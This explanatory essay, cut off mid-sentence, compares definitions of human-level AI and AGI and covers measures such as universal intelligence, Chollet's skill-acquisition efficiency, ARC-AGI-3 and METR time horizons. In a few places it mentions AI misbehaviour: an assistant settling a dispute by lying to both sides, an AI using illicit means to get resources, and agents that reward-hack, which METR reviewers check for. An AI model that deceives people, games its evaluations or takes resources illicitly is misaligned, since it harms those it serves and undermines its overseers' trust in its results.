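# Defining human-level AI: learning, complex tasks and social competence

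## What a definition of human-level AI has to settle

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that matches a stated group of humans on a stated range of abilities. Researchers and companies have defined the phrase in many ways. One family of definitions starts from three things people do in ordinary working life. They learn and adapt, carry out complex tasks, and deal competently with other people. A three-part definition requires all three. No canonical text sets it out, and each author has a version, often with an element missing. Many of them write instead about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad ability across many kinds of task, but they disagree about how broad and how able it must be.

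A firm might install an AI system as an office assistant and give it a set of procedures to learn, a month-long project to run, and a dispute between two colleagues to settle.

Learning the firm's procedures requires adaptation, which means acquiring new skill or knowledge in a situation the system was not prepared for. The rules for approving spending appear in no textbook and differ from those of the firm next door, and the finance director changes them in the second week. A system that knows all of accountancy but cannot learn these rules is not much use to the firm.

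Complex tasks require a system to keep a long project coherent as well as learn. For example, a system moving a firm's records to a new supplier could understand every rule on first reading and still forget in week three what it promised the supplier in week one, or fail to notice that a late contract has made the rest of its plan impossible.

In the dispute, two colleagues blame each other for a missed deadline. Each leaves something out, and the assistant can't find the answer in any document. To make progress, it needs theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want, feel and intend. It also has to persuade both colleagues, because even a correct verdict won't resolve the dispute if they ignore it. Social competence means understanding others, acting appropriately among them, and reaching goals that depend on them.

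Learning, complex tasks and social competence overlap. New employees learn many procedures by asking colleagues, and most long projects require following up with people who don't reply. But it is easy to imagine a system that manages two of the three and fails the other, which is a reason to name each one separately in the definition.

### How the term AGI arose

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), in which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could destabilise relations between armed states. He used the term for systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and can serve in almost any phase of "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence.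 His examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. The definition includes learning, in the word "acquire", but it focuses mainly on tasks and doesn't mention dealing with other people. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, quote Gubrud without the words "industrial or military", which makes his definition look more general than it was.

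The term was coined again, independently, a few years later. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities, under the working title "Real AI". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Goertzel recalled that he thought this title too edgy, because specialised AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to about 2002 in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, while Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, give 2001. It seems nobody involved knew of Gubrud's paper until later.

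In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) gave what they called a loose definition of AGI. Under this definition, an AGI has some self-understanding and "autonomous self-control", can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems that it did not know about when it was built. So complex tasks and learning, two elements of the three-part definition, appeared together from the start.

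### Narrow, general, superhuman, conscious

The editors wanted a name that would set their work apart from narrow AI, meaning programs for one specialised job such as playing chess, diagnosing diseases or driving cars. A chess program that can beat every living player is still narrow because it only plays chess. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a later volume on AGI, Wang and Goertzel add that a general system can extend what it does to fundamentally new areas. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the label appealed to researchers who thought their field had shrunk to single tasks. In the same article, Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, calls it "a pejorative" because it implied that everyone else was wasting their time.

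"Human-level" and "general" also mean different things. Goertzel and Pennachin considered the name "Human-Level Intelligence" but rejected it because people's competence varies greatly from task to task, and the phrase is hard to apply to a machine whose design is nothing like a human mind. In the book's introductory chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, they go further and call human intelligence "not all that general", since much of it serves social interaction, vision and movement. For instance, most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but do much better when the same problem concerns a familiar social situation. A machine could therefore match humans without being general in any wider sense. It could also be general without matching humans. In Levels of AGI, a 2023 framework from Google DeepMind, an "Emerging" AGI has some ability across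 a broad range of domains but falls below the median skilled human in most of them.

A definition also has to separate human-level AI from superintelligence. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a research organisation that tests AI systems, defines superintelligence as AI more capable at intellectual tasks than every skilled human, and treats it as something AGI might lead to. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page from a project that surveys AI researchers, explains why the line is hard to draw. If "human-level" means at least as good as a human at every mental skill, a machine qualifies only when its weakest skill reaches human level, and by then it will probably be far better than people at many others. The page also considers a looser definition, under which a machine need only be competitive with a human overall and can be weak at some skills. But that could include machines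 such as microscopes, which nobody considers human-level AI, because firms already pay more for some of them than for a worker.

Whether human-level AI must be conscious is a separate question. Gubrud wrote that his systems need not be "conscious". Goertzel avoided the older phrase "strong AI" partly because philosophers already used it for the thesis, associated with John Searle, that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. In an early chapter, he and Pennachin described AGI as a program with its own worries and feelings, but their considered view there is that intelligence concerns "what, not how". Burnell and colleagues likewise look only at what a system accomplishes. By that standard, the office assistant doesn't need to feel anything when it settles the dispute.

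### The choices that every definition makes

Even with the neighbouring ideas out of the way, anyone who defines human-level AI has several decisions left, and authors often make them silently.

A definition of human-level AI has to settle whether the system must learn a task or only do it. If a vendor programs a firm's procedures into an AI assistant before delivery, the assistant can perform perfectly on its first day without having learned anything. Pennachin and Goertzel discount the General Problem Solver, an early program that solved puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, for this reason.

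A definition also has to settle which tasks count. OpenAI's 2018 charter refers to systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", which leaves out anything nobody pays for. METR counts only non-physical work, so an assistant that plans the records move but cannot lift a box would pass. Mitchell notes that common definitions of AGI stopped covering physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects.

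The reference human is the person or population whose performance sets the standard. An assistant might settle disputes as well as the average employee but much worse than a professional mediator. METR sets the standard at expert level. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They argue that real-world tasks draw on abilities that people develop fully only in adulthood and usually improve at school.

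The cost, time and tools allowed matter as much. AI Impacts raises the case of an AI that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year. Such a machine would matter a great deal for how people respond to human-level AI, or for whether it might use illicit means to get resources, but it would put nobody out of work. For the labour market, the relevant machine is one that costs the same as a person. Pennachin and Goertzel observe that someone with strong logic and weak social sense might reason through a difficult social problem, but very slowly. A mediator who needs a month to do so is no help to colleagues who have to work together every day. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures its skill at searching rather than its memory. Burnell and colleagues ask that human participants at least have the same tools as the machine.

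A definition must set a pass mark for how close an AI has to come to human performance. AI Impacts imagines an AI that replaces all hairdressers while giving slightly worse haircuts at a much lower price. If a definition excludes such cases, machines could replace everyone without ever being "human-level". But including them makes the line hard to draw, because a buyer may prefer a machine's product for all sorts of reasons.

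Finally, a definition needs an aggregation rule, which turns scores on several abilities into one verdict. Suppose the assistant outperforms 95% of staff at learning procedures, 95% at running projects and 20% at settling disputes. It would pass a rule that averages these scores, because the average of 70% is above the median, but fail a rule that requires at least the median on each ability. Burnell and colleagues keep the scores separate, as a profile over ten faculties, and treat a score below the human median on any of them as a significant weakness. That standard is severe for people. If ten abilities varied independently, only one person in 1,024 would beat the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share is larger, but many capable adults would still score below the median on at least one.

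### Concepts, operational definitions and benchmarks

Goertzel and Pennachin's formula about complex problems in a variety of contexts is a conceptual definition. It gives the meaning of a term, but it would not help two people who disagree about whether a particular machine qualifies. An operational definition is a test or measurement that yields a verdict, such as the Turing test, in which a program must pass for a human in conversation. A benchmark is narrower, consisting of a particular set of test items and a scoring method. Its results can support a verdict only if there is a good argument that the items represent the ability in question.

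Most published definitions go beyond a concept but do not fully specify a test. Levels of AGI grades systems against percentages of skilled humans but, as Scientific American reported, does not specify which tasks to use, how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one, or how to establish the human comparison. The later DeepMind framework fills in some of these details. Evaluators give the system and a human sample the same private tasks for each faculty, with the same instructions and response format, then calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on that faculty. Burnell and colleagues leave open how to combine several task scores within a faculty and do not name a profile that would certify a system as AGI. They want further scrutiny even of a system in the 99th percentile on every faculty, because no practical sample captures the full range of human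 ability.

A person who passes the bar exam can usually do various other things that the exam does not test. Mitchell objects that we cannot infer the same of a machine, since it may be repeating its training data. A perfect paper on the theory of mediation would be poor evidence that an AI assistant can calm two angry colleagues. Better scoring cannot fix this weakness in benchmarks, so people can agree on every score and still dispute the 2026 claims that AGI has arrived.

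Capability, what a system can do, also differs from propensity, what it tends to do. The assistant may be able to hear both colleagues fairly and still tend to side with the senior one. Burnell and colleagues measure only capability, and treat a system's willingness to take risks and its alignment with human values as a separate subject. The distinction is sharpest for social skills. Their list of these includes deception and persuasion alongside cooperation and negotiation, though they note that the first two could be harmful depending on the context. An assistant that ends the dispute by lying to both parties has shown considerable social ability, but a definition based on capability doesn't cover whether a firm would want such an assistant.

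### The uneven place of the social element

Set side by side, the definitions differ most over other people.

| Definition | Learning | Tasks | Reference human | Social element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, *Nanotechnology and International Security* | Acquires general knowledge | Almost any industrial or military operation | "The human brain" | Not named |
| Goertzel and Pennachin | Learns to solve new problems | Varied complex problems | None stated | Not named |
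| OpenAI's charter | Not named | Most economically valuable work | "Humans" | Not named |
| High-level machine intelligence, AI Impacts | Not named | Every task, with an exception for tasks where being human is an advantage | Human workers | Not named |
| METR | Not named | The vast majority of non-physical work, including months-long projects | Experts | Not named |
| Burnell and colleagues | One of ten faculties | Problem solving, one of ten faculties | Adults with upper secondary education | One of ten faculties |

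Defenders of the task-based definitions can fairly reply that much paid work consists of managing, selling and negotiating, so a machine that does the work must have the social skill. But a system could meet a definition that requires it to outperform humans at "most" economically valuable work and still fail at the part that involves persuading people. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the term in AI Impacts' expert surveys, rules this out by requiring that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". However, respondents are told to ignore aspects of tasks where being human is intrinsically an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member. It is unclear whether this exception covers two colleagues who would accept a ruling only from a person, so respondents have to guess.

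The social element is only implicit in Pennachin and Goertzel's chapter. Their AGI should be able to learn from "other intelligent systems, and teachers", which includes other people as sources of lessons. They also devote a section to the social nature of intelligence, but it covers methods of building AGI, such as programs that compete with one another or cooperate like ants, and sets no condition that a finished system must meet. Older predictions were more explicit about social ability. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, forecast machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and "play office politics".

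Burnell and colleagues explicitly include social cognition, the ability to interpret social information and respond appropriately in social situations. They class it, like problem solving, as a composite faculty that draws on several more basic ones, whereas they class learning as a basic faculty. They also report that useful benchmarks exist for problem solving, but that existing tests of both learning and social cognition have large gaps.

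## Learning and adaptation as the core of intelligence

Psychologists treated learning as central to intelligence long before anyone tried to build an intelligent machine. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collects definitions from psychology, including "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience" and "the capacity to acquire capacity". Such definitions are hard to apply to children. A four-year-old learns quickly but can't do much, while an adult can do a great deal and may learn slowly, so it isn't obvious which is more intelligent.

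Legg and Hutter think that whether solving a problem shows intelligence depends on how much time we allow. Someone who solves a hard problem at once is probably drawing on experience, and someone with unlimited time could try every possible answer. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem permits. Making this definition precise enough to rank machines requires further decisions, and researchers have made incompatible ones.

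### Performance across every computable environment

Informally, Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent receives observations and rewards, and responds with actions. For the office assistant, an observation might be an expense claim, the action might be approving it, and the reward might be a number that reflects how well the decision turned out. The agent has to work out the goal from the rewards.

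Their formal measure is a weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.
- π is the agent, which is a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which is a rule for producing the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
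- V(μ, π) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen reference computer.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Suppose there are only two environments. The first has complexity 3 and rewards the agent for pressing a button. The second, a small game with several rules, has complexity 10. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024, so the button counts 128 times as much as the game. An agent that earns 0.5 from the button and a perfect 1 from the game scores 0.0625 + 0.00098, or about 0.063. An agent that earns 0.6 from the button and nothing from the game scores 0.075 and ranks higher.

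Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because any set of observations fits many hypotheses, and they regard preferring the simplest as part of intelligence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The weighting rewards agents, on average, for making the simpler guess. It also means that the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to the measure, because the theorem assumes that all environments count equally. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity.

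The weighting strongly affects how much social competence counts. A program that describes an environment containing a colleague must also describe the colleague, and even 100 extra bits would reduce the environment's weight by a factor of about 10^30. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, argue that for most reference computers the probability of any social interaction is almost zero, so the measure suits agents bound for Mars better than agents that live among animals and people. They concede that there could be a reference computer on which other agents take few bits to describe. But finding one would amount to writing the social world into the definition by hand.

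Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose a different weighting, the Darwin-Wallace distribution. It starts with agents generated at random, with simple ones favoured, and places them in a shared environment. Agents that earn little reward are more likely to die, and new agents replace them. The environment is also replaced periodically, so that the survivors are good at coping with one another and not just with one set of rules. After many rounds, capable companions become much more probable. This matters because, as *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012) points out, adding agents as unreactive as a stone doesn't make an environment social. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues admit that nobody can compute their distribution exactly, and suggest building tests in stages instead, with agents that passed one level accompanying the candidates at the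 next.

Other agents cause a further problem for AIXI, the theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible Υ. AIXI considers every computable environment, weighs each by its simplicity and its fit with past observations, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. But AIXI is not itself computable, so it does not consider worlds that contain a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025), which Hutter co-authored, repairs this by having agents predict their own actions along with everything else. It proves that such agents can predict one another consistently, through the whole regress in which each predicts the other predicting it. The proof concerns idealised agents, so it shows that the theory can accommodate social reasoning, but not that any existing system does it well.

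AIXI is incomputable because it depends on K, which no program can calculate exactly, and Υ is incomputable for the same reason. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that constructing a practical test is "not straightforward". Universal intelligence is therefore an exact concept, but not yet an operational definition.

### Adaptation under scarcity

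In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang (2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". He wants a working definition that stays close to common usage, draws a sharp boundary, leads to fruitful research and is as simple as possible.

Insufficient knowledge means that the system faces problems its existing knowledge doesn't settle. Insufficient resources means that it has limited memory, computing power and time. The office assistant is in this position when a claim arrives that no rule covers and the employee needs an answer before lunch. It has to decide based on the past cases that seem closest, and revise its approach if the finance director objects. A program that sorts a list of names by a fixed method is never in this position, because it has all the knowledge it needs and the method always finishes. Even if it runs very fast, it is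 not intelligent under Wang's definition.

Legg and Hutter had already considered an earlier version of this definition and thought the resource condition either superfluous or wrong. If every real system has limited resources, the definition does not need to mention them. And if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter add that a rat with human-level learning would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller.

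The two definitions differ most over AIXI, which is the most intelligent agent possible under one and doesn't count as intelligent under the other because it has unlimited computing power. The disagreement matters little for machines that anyone could build. A bigger weakness in Wang's definition is that adaptation alone doesn't guarantee competence. An assistant might revise its approach after every complaint and still get most claims wrong. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving task success a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how we talk about animals and human experts.

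### Efficiency in acquiring skill

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, keeps success in the definition but measures it against what it took to get there. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a stated range of tasks. In outline, each task contributes

value of the task × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the full formula averages this over the possible courses of training and then over the tasks.

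Priors are the task-relevant knowledge a system has before training. Chollet takes the shortest program that solves the task well enough and measures what fraction of it the untrained system already contains. A system that starts with the entire solution has priors of 1, and irrelevant knowledge adds almost nothing.

Experience is the relevant information in training that is still new to the system. If the system fails to absorb a piece of information, that information counts as experience again the next time it appears.

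Generalization difficulty is how far the solution differs from what would have sufficed in training. Suppose a system has seen −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The rule "positive numbers are true" fits both examples but fails on a new one, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A system that stored the examples and copied the label of the nearest one would have been right. Chollet describes generalization difficulty in words as the fraction of the solution that the shortest training solution explains, but his formula gives the unexplained fraction, which his argument depends on. The version in his final measure also leaves out whatever the initial system supplies.

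Two hypothetical assistants learn the firm's expense rules equally well, but one needs ten corrected claims and the other needs a hundred. For both, the skill and the value of the task are 1, the priors are 0.2 and the generalization difficulty is 0.4. If the fast learner's experience is 0.6, its score is 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6), or 0.5. If the slow learner's experience is 3.8, its score is 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 3.8), or 0.1. Both would do equally well on a test of the finished skill. Seeing the other ninety claims wouldn't lower the fast learner's score, because it would learn nothing new from them.

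Chollet rejects the idea of measuring all intelligence on one absolute scale. He thinks a measure always applies to some range of tasks, and that the human range is the only one we can assess meaningfully at present. He doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything we ordinarily mean by the word.

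### A lookup table, a chess engine and a person with amnesia

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can carry on any conversation by looking up each reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter reply that they "simply do not care" how a machine succeeds. For them, the table would be intelligent if it produced good actions across a huge range of environments. Wang's definition excludes it because it never adapts. Chollet's formula gives it a score of zero, since the table contains every solution from the start and generalization difficulty is therefore zero. Nobody could build such a table, but smaller versions of the problem are common, because a system trained on the test questions is partly a lookup table.

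All three definitions rate a chess engine poorly. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him, would be useless until its engineers modified it. Deep Blue's Υ is lower than that of a crude program that only tracks which actions have been rewarded, because the crude program gains some reward in almost every environment. Engines that teach themselves are harder to classify. Chollet separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces, and a network trained to play one game is a skill program. On his account, any intelligence belongs to the training process that made the network.

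An experienced accountant who can no longer form lasting memories after a brain injury may still be able to explain tax law and follow an argument. She can also work through a new problem as long as it stays in front of her, but she will have forgotten it by the next day.

Legg and Hutter's agent acts on its whole history, so losing most of that history must lower the score of a patient with amnesia. They show with toy agents that one able to recall its last two steps outscores one that can't recall its own previous action, for instance in a game that rewards alternating between "up" and "down". But many simple environments need little memory, so her score might stay fairly high. On Wang's definition, she adapts for minutes at a time, and it is unclear from his wording whether that is long enough. On Chollet's, everything she learned before the injury counts as priors. She would score normally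 on tasks she can learn in one sitting and zero on those that need a week of practice.

Most people would say that she is still intelligent but could not do her old job. A definition of human-level AI has to specify whether it means intelligence or the ability to do a job. The choice matters a good deal for present systems, which resemble her in this respect.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness

Chollet's 2019 paper also proposed ARC, a benchmark made of grid puzzles. To make the test fair, he wanted it to assume only the knowledge people seem to be born with, such as a sense of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. He wanted to exclude language and learned symbols such as arrows so that nobody would have an advantage from having studied.

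The third version applies the same idea to interactive games. *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, describes each environment as a turn-based game without instructions. The player has to try actions, see what changes, work out what counts as winning and then plan how to do it. The score depends on how many actions the player uses compared with people, not just on the share of games solved. The human baseline is that people can solve 100% of the environments, though any one person may not be able to solve them all.

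Machines began far below that. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier score was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, as the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). On 3 September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that the new model had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

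A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, carries out the actions it chooses and controls how much of the past it can see at each step. In a long game, the record of moves can grow longer than a model can usefully read at once, so only some of it can be kept. The foundation compares models using its Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. Its Provider Adapter harness lets the model use context-management features that OpenAI designed. Both results date from the same day, so the 37-point gap can't be due to progress over time.

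Which score is right depends on whether "the system" means the product that a customer uses or the model alone. The features are part of the product, so testing it without them is a bit like testing a person without her notebook. If the system is the model alone, part of the credit for the 99.9% belongs to OpenAI's engineers. Chollet's formula suggests a way to divide the credit, because it counts anything built in beforehand as priors, in proportion to how much of the solution it supplies. A general method for summarising long records would supply very little of the solution to any particular game, while a method tuned to games of this sort would supply more. The two scores alone can't show which kind of method the features are closer to.

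In the self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) argues that people still do part of the adapting when they choose a prompt, a fine-tuning setting or a rule for retrieving documents. His standard, a system with no settings for people to tune, is too strict to be much use as a definition of human-level AI, since human workers also depend on managers who decide what they see. But he is right that a score for adaptation should come with an account of who did the adapting.

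OpenAI said that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The foundation said that it was not claiming Astra is AGI.

### Whether learning has to last

A language model can pick up a new rule from its prompt and apply it immediately, which researchers call in-context learning. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so the rule doesn't carry over to later conversations the way retained learning would.

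Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, defines learning as a process in which errors and other criticism cause knowledge to become "durably embedded" in a system's internal state. A pocket calculator contains knowledge about arithmetic, but mistakes never improve it. Thomas thinks language models in use are in much the same position. They learn during training, but afterwards their errors typically don't change their weights. He argues that even training only moves a model within a space of possibilities that its architecture fixes in advance. Adding an external memory does change that space, but engineers make that change, not the model.

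The opposite view is that it shouldn't matter where a system stores what it learns. Legg and Hutter define an agent as a rule that maps histories to actions, so their measure doesn't depend on whether the learning is stored in weights, in a prompt or in a file of notes. Chollet's framework allows either view. If the trained model is a skill program, it uses a prompt only as working memory, as part of a skill it already has, but if the learning system is the model together with its context, the same behaviour counts as acquiring a skill. For simplicity, his formalism also starts each task from a blank state, so it doesn't reward carrying skill from one task to the next, though he notes that one could extend it to lifelong learning.

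Suppose the finance director changes the spending rules on Monday. An AI assistant that writes the change in a file and rereads the file every morning does what the firm needs, and can reasonably be said to have learned the rule. But skills are harder to store in a file than rules. After a year, a good human assistant can tell from the tone of an email which expense claims will cause trouble, though she might not be able to write down how. A system that had to rebuild that sense every morning from a growing set of notes might do it badly, or too slowly to be useful.

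It therefore seems better to test whether a system retains what it learns than to specify where the learning must be stored. If a correction made on Monday improves the system's work on Friday and the next month, without anyone repeating it, the system has learned in the sense that matters for the job. Notes that the system keeps for itself count as learning under this test, but a prompt that an employee has to rewrite each day does not.

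Direct evidence on how well systems pass such a test is scarce, partly because of the gaps that Burnell and colleagues found in existing tests of learning. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) gave GPT-5 a zero for long-term memory storage, but that model is now more than a year old. The obvious remedy is to keep training a model on what it encounters at work, but this is hampered by catastrophic forgetting, in which later training overwrites earlier competence. The two Astra results are the most informative recent figures, but they are indirect evidence. They suggest that a model can do nearly all the learning these games demand within a session if the software around it manages the record well. They don't show whether it would be any better at a similar game a month later.

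### From puzzles to the office

Even perfect adaptation on ARC-AGI-3 might not carry over to ordinary work. Legg and Hutter note that a good intelligence test should have predictive power, as when a child's score predicts later results at school. Mitchell's objection about the bar exam also applies here. Legg and Hutter's version is that a machine that is only a collection of special methods for answering test questions could get a respectable IQ score but be almost useless at anything else.

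Keeping the puzzles secret and unfamiliar helps with this, but puzzles still differ from jobs. ARC-style tests isolate learning by leaving out language and acquired knowledge, which make up most of office work. Feedback also differs, since a game shows the player what each action changed, while an assistant that offends a colleague may not find out for months, and then only from somebody else.

Chollet's definition supports the objection, since he holds that a measure applies only to the range of tasks it covers. Using efficient learning in wordless games as evidence about anything else, such as accountancy, therefore requires a further argument. One such argument is that almost any new job involves exploring an unfamiliar situation and working out what it requires. Researchers could check whether the skill transfers by comparing scores on such games with how quickly the same systems learn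 real procedures.

The case for transfer is weakest where other people are involved, because colleagues, unlike the rules of a game, change in response to the assistant. Meulemans and colleagues argue that standard reinforcement learning, in which a system repeats what earned reward in the past, suits stable environments but breaks down when the other participants are learning too. They point out that the most impressive results with several learning agents come from pure competition or pure cooperation. Situations that mix the two, as most offices do, were still an unsolved problem when they wrote in late 2025.

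## Performing complex tasks as the measure of human-level AI

High scores on wordless games are weak evidence that a system can do office work, so many definitions are based on performance of the work itself rather than on learning. By this measure, the office assistant passes if the firm's records reach the new supplier intact and on time. It doesn't matter whether it learned how to move them last week or could already do so when it was installed.

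### What makes a task complex

A question can be difficult without being a complex task. Only a specialist may be able to answer a question about how two countries' tax treaties interact, but the specialist can do it in a minute. Moving a set of records is complex even though no single step is that hard, because the move takes a month, most steps depend on earlier ones, nobody knows at the outset which files are corrupt, and several people have to do their parts in the right order.

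Dependent steps matter because errors compound. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will answer about 99 of 100 separate questions correctly, but it will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time if any error ruins the result. Errors do less damage in real projects because a worker who notices a mistake can go back and fix it, so noticing mistakes is a large part of the skill.

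A task can take a long time without being complex. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could take one each. METR's typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

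In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) include uncertainty and coordination in a list adapted from earlier work on AI architectures. They want to test systems in changing, open environments, where a fixed library of objects and events would not be enough. They also want other agents to affect the system's performance.

### Nilsson's employment test

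In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs they can do acceptably measures progress. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces his sample of 22 jobs, which includes paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, financial examiner, and marriage and family counsellor. He took them from a public list of more than 1,500 jobs, according to his lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008). Machines that could do 300 of 1,500 jobs would score 20%. Unlike METR's definition of AGI, Nilsson's test includes physical work.

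Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult. He replied by asking what they thought "human-level" meant, since "humans do all of those things".

MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) points out that Nilsson first required programs to perform the jobs, then decided that the capability to automate them was enough. He expected many of the jobs to disappear for other reasons, as making buggy whips did. The change also allows a capable machine to pass even if a union agreement or a cautious employer keeps it from doing the job.

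In the abstract that Adams and colleagues quote, Nilsson recommends that researchers build "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than automate jobs one at a time with special-purpose systems. These systems would start with minimal but still extensive built-in abilities. The score on his test, however, depends on the number of jobs automated and not on how the skills were acquired, so 1,500 separate programs would score as well as one system that had learned all 1,500 jobs.

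MIRI suggests putting the test into practice by writing a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence. It doubts that any single person could pass a long list of these exams, so the test compares the system with a whole workforce rather than with one person. MIRI defends this by arguing that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly any one of the exams after a lifetime of training for it, and that a general system would train itself much faster. That defence assumes the system can learn, which the exams don't test.

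### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". "Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that needs someone to direct each step. "Outperform" is stricter than Nilsson's "acceptably", since a machine that only equalled a good paralegal would not meet the standard.

"Most" is harder to define, because it could refer to jobs or to wages. If 60 people in an economy earn £20,000 a year and 40 earn £100,000, a machine that outperforms only the first group can do 60% of the jobs, but those jobs account for only 23% of the wages. The charter's wording doesn't settle which figure matters. Wages would also shift once the machine went on sale, because work that a machine does cheaply loses much of its market value.

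Some definitions use economic results instead of tasks. METR mentions two such thresholds, $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world GDP. These are easy to check, but whether a system meets them depends on prices, competition and regulation as well as on what the system can do.

### Levels of AGI

Levels of AGI, by Meredith Ringel Morris and her co-authors, classifies AI systems by performance and generality instead of setting a single threshold. It has several levels of performance and two categories of generality. A system is narrow if it does one task or a clearly bounded set, and general if it does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill.

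| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
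| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

"Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question, so the comparison for English writing leaves out anyone who can't write English. This makes the percentiles much more demanding than they look, because the median skilled translator translates better than nearly everyone alive.

A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most tasks. In 2023, "Levels of AGI" rated chatbots Competent at short essays and simple programming but Emerging at most other tasks, and therefore Emerging overall. The grid describes uneven abilities better than a yes-or-no definition does. However, because the standard is "most" tasks, a system could reach a level without performing social tasks at that level, and OpenAI's charter has the same gap.

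### How METR measures a time horizon

None of these definitions includes a way to measure whether an AI meets it. The closest is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It uses the time people need for a task as a measure of its difficulty.

METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do most of them as quickly as they can. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR lacks reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

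An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and software scores the results. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the score without doing the work.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

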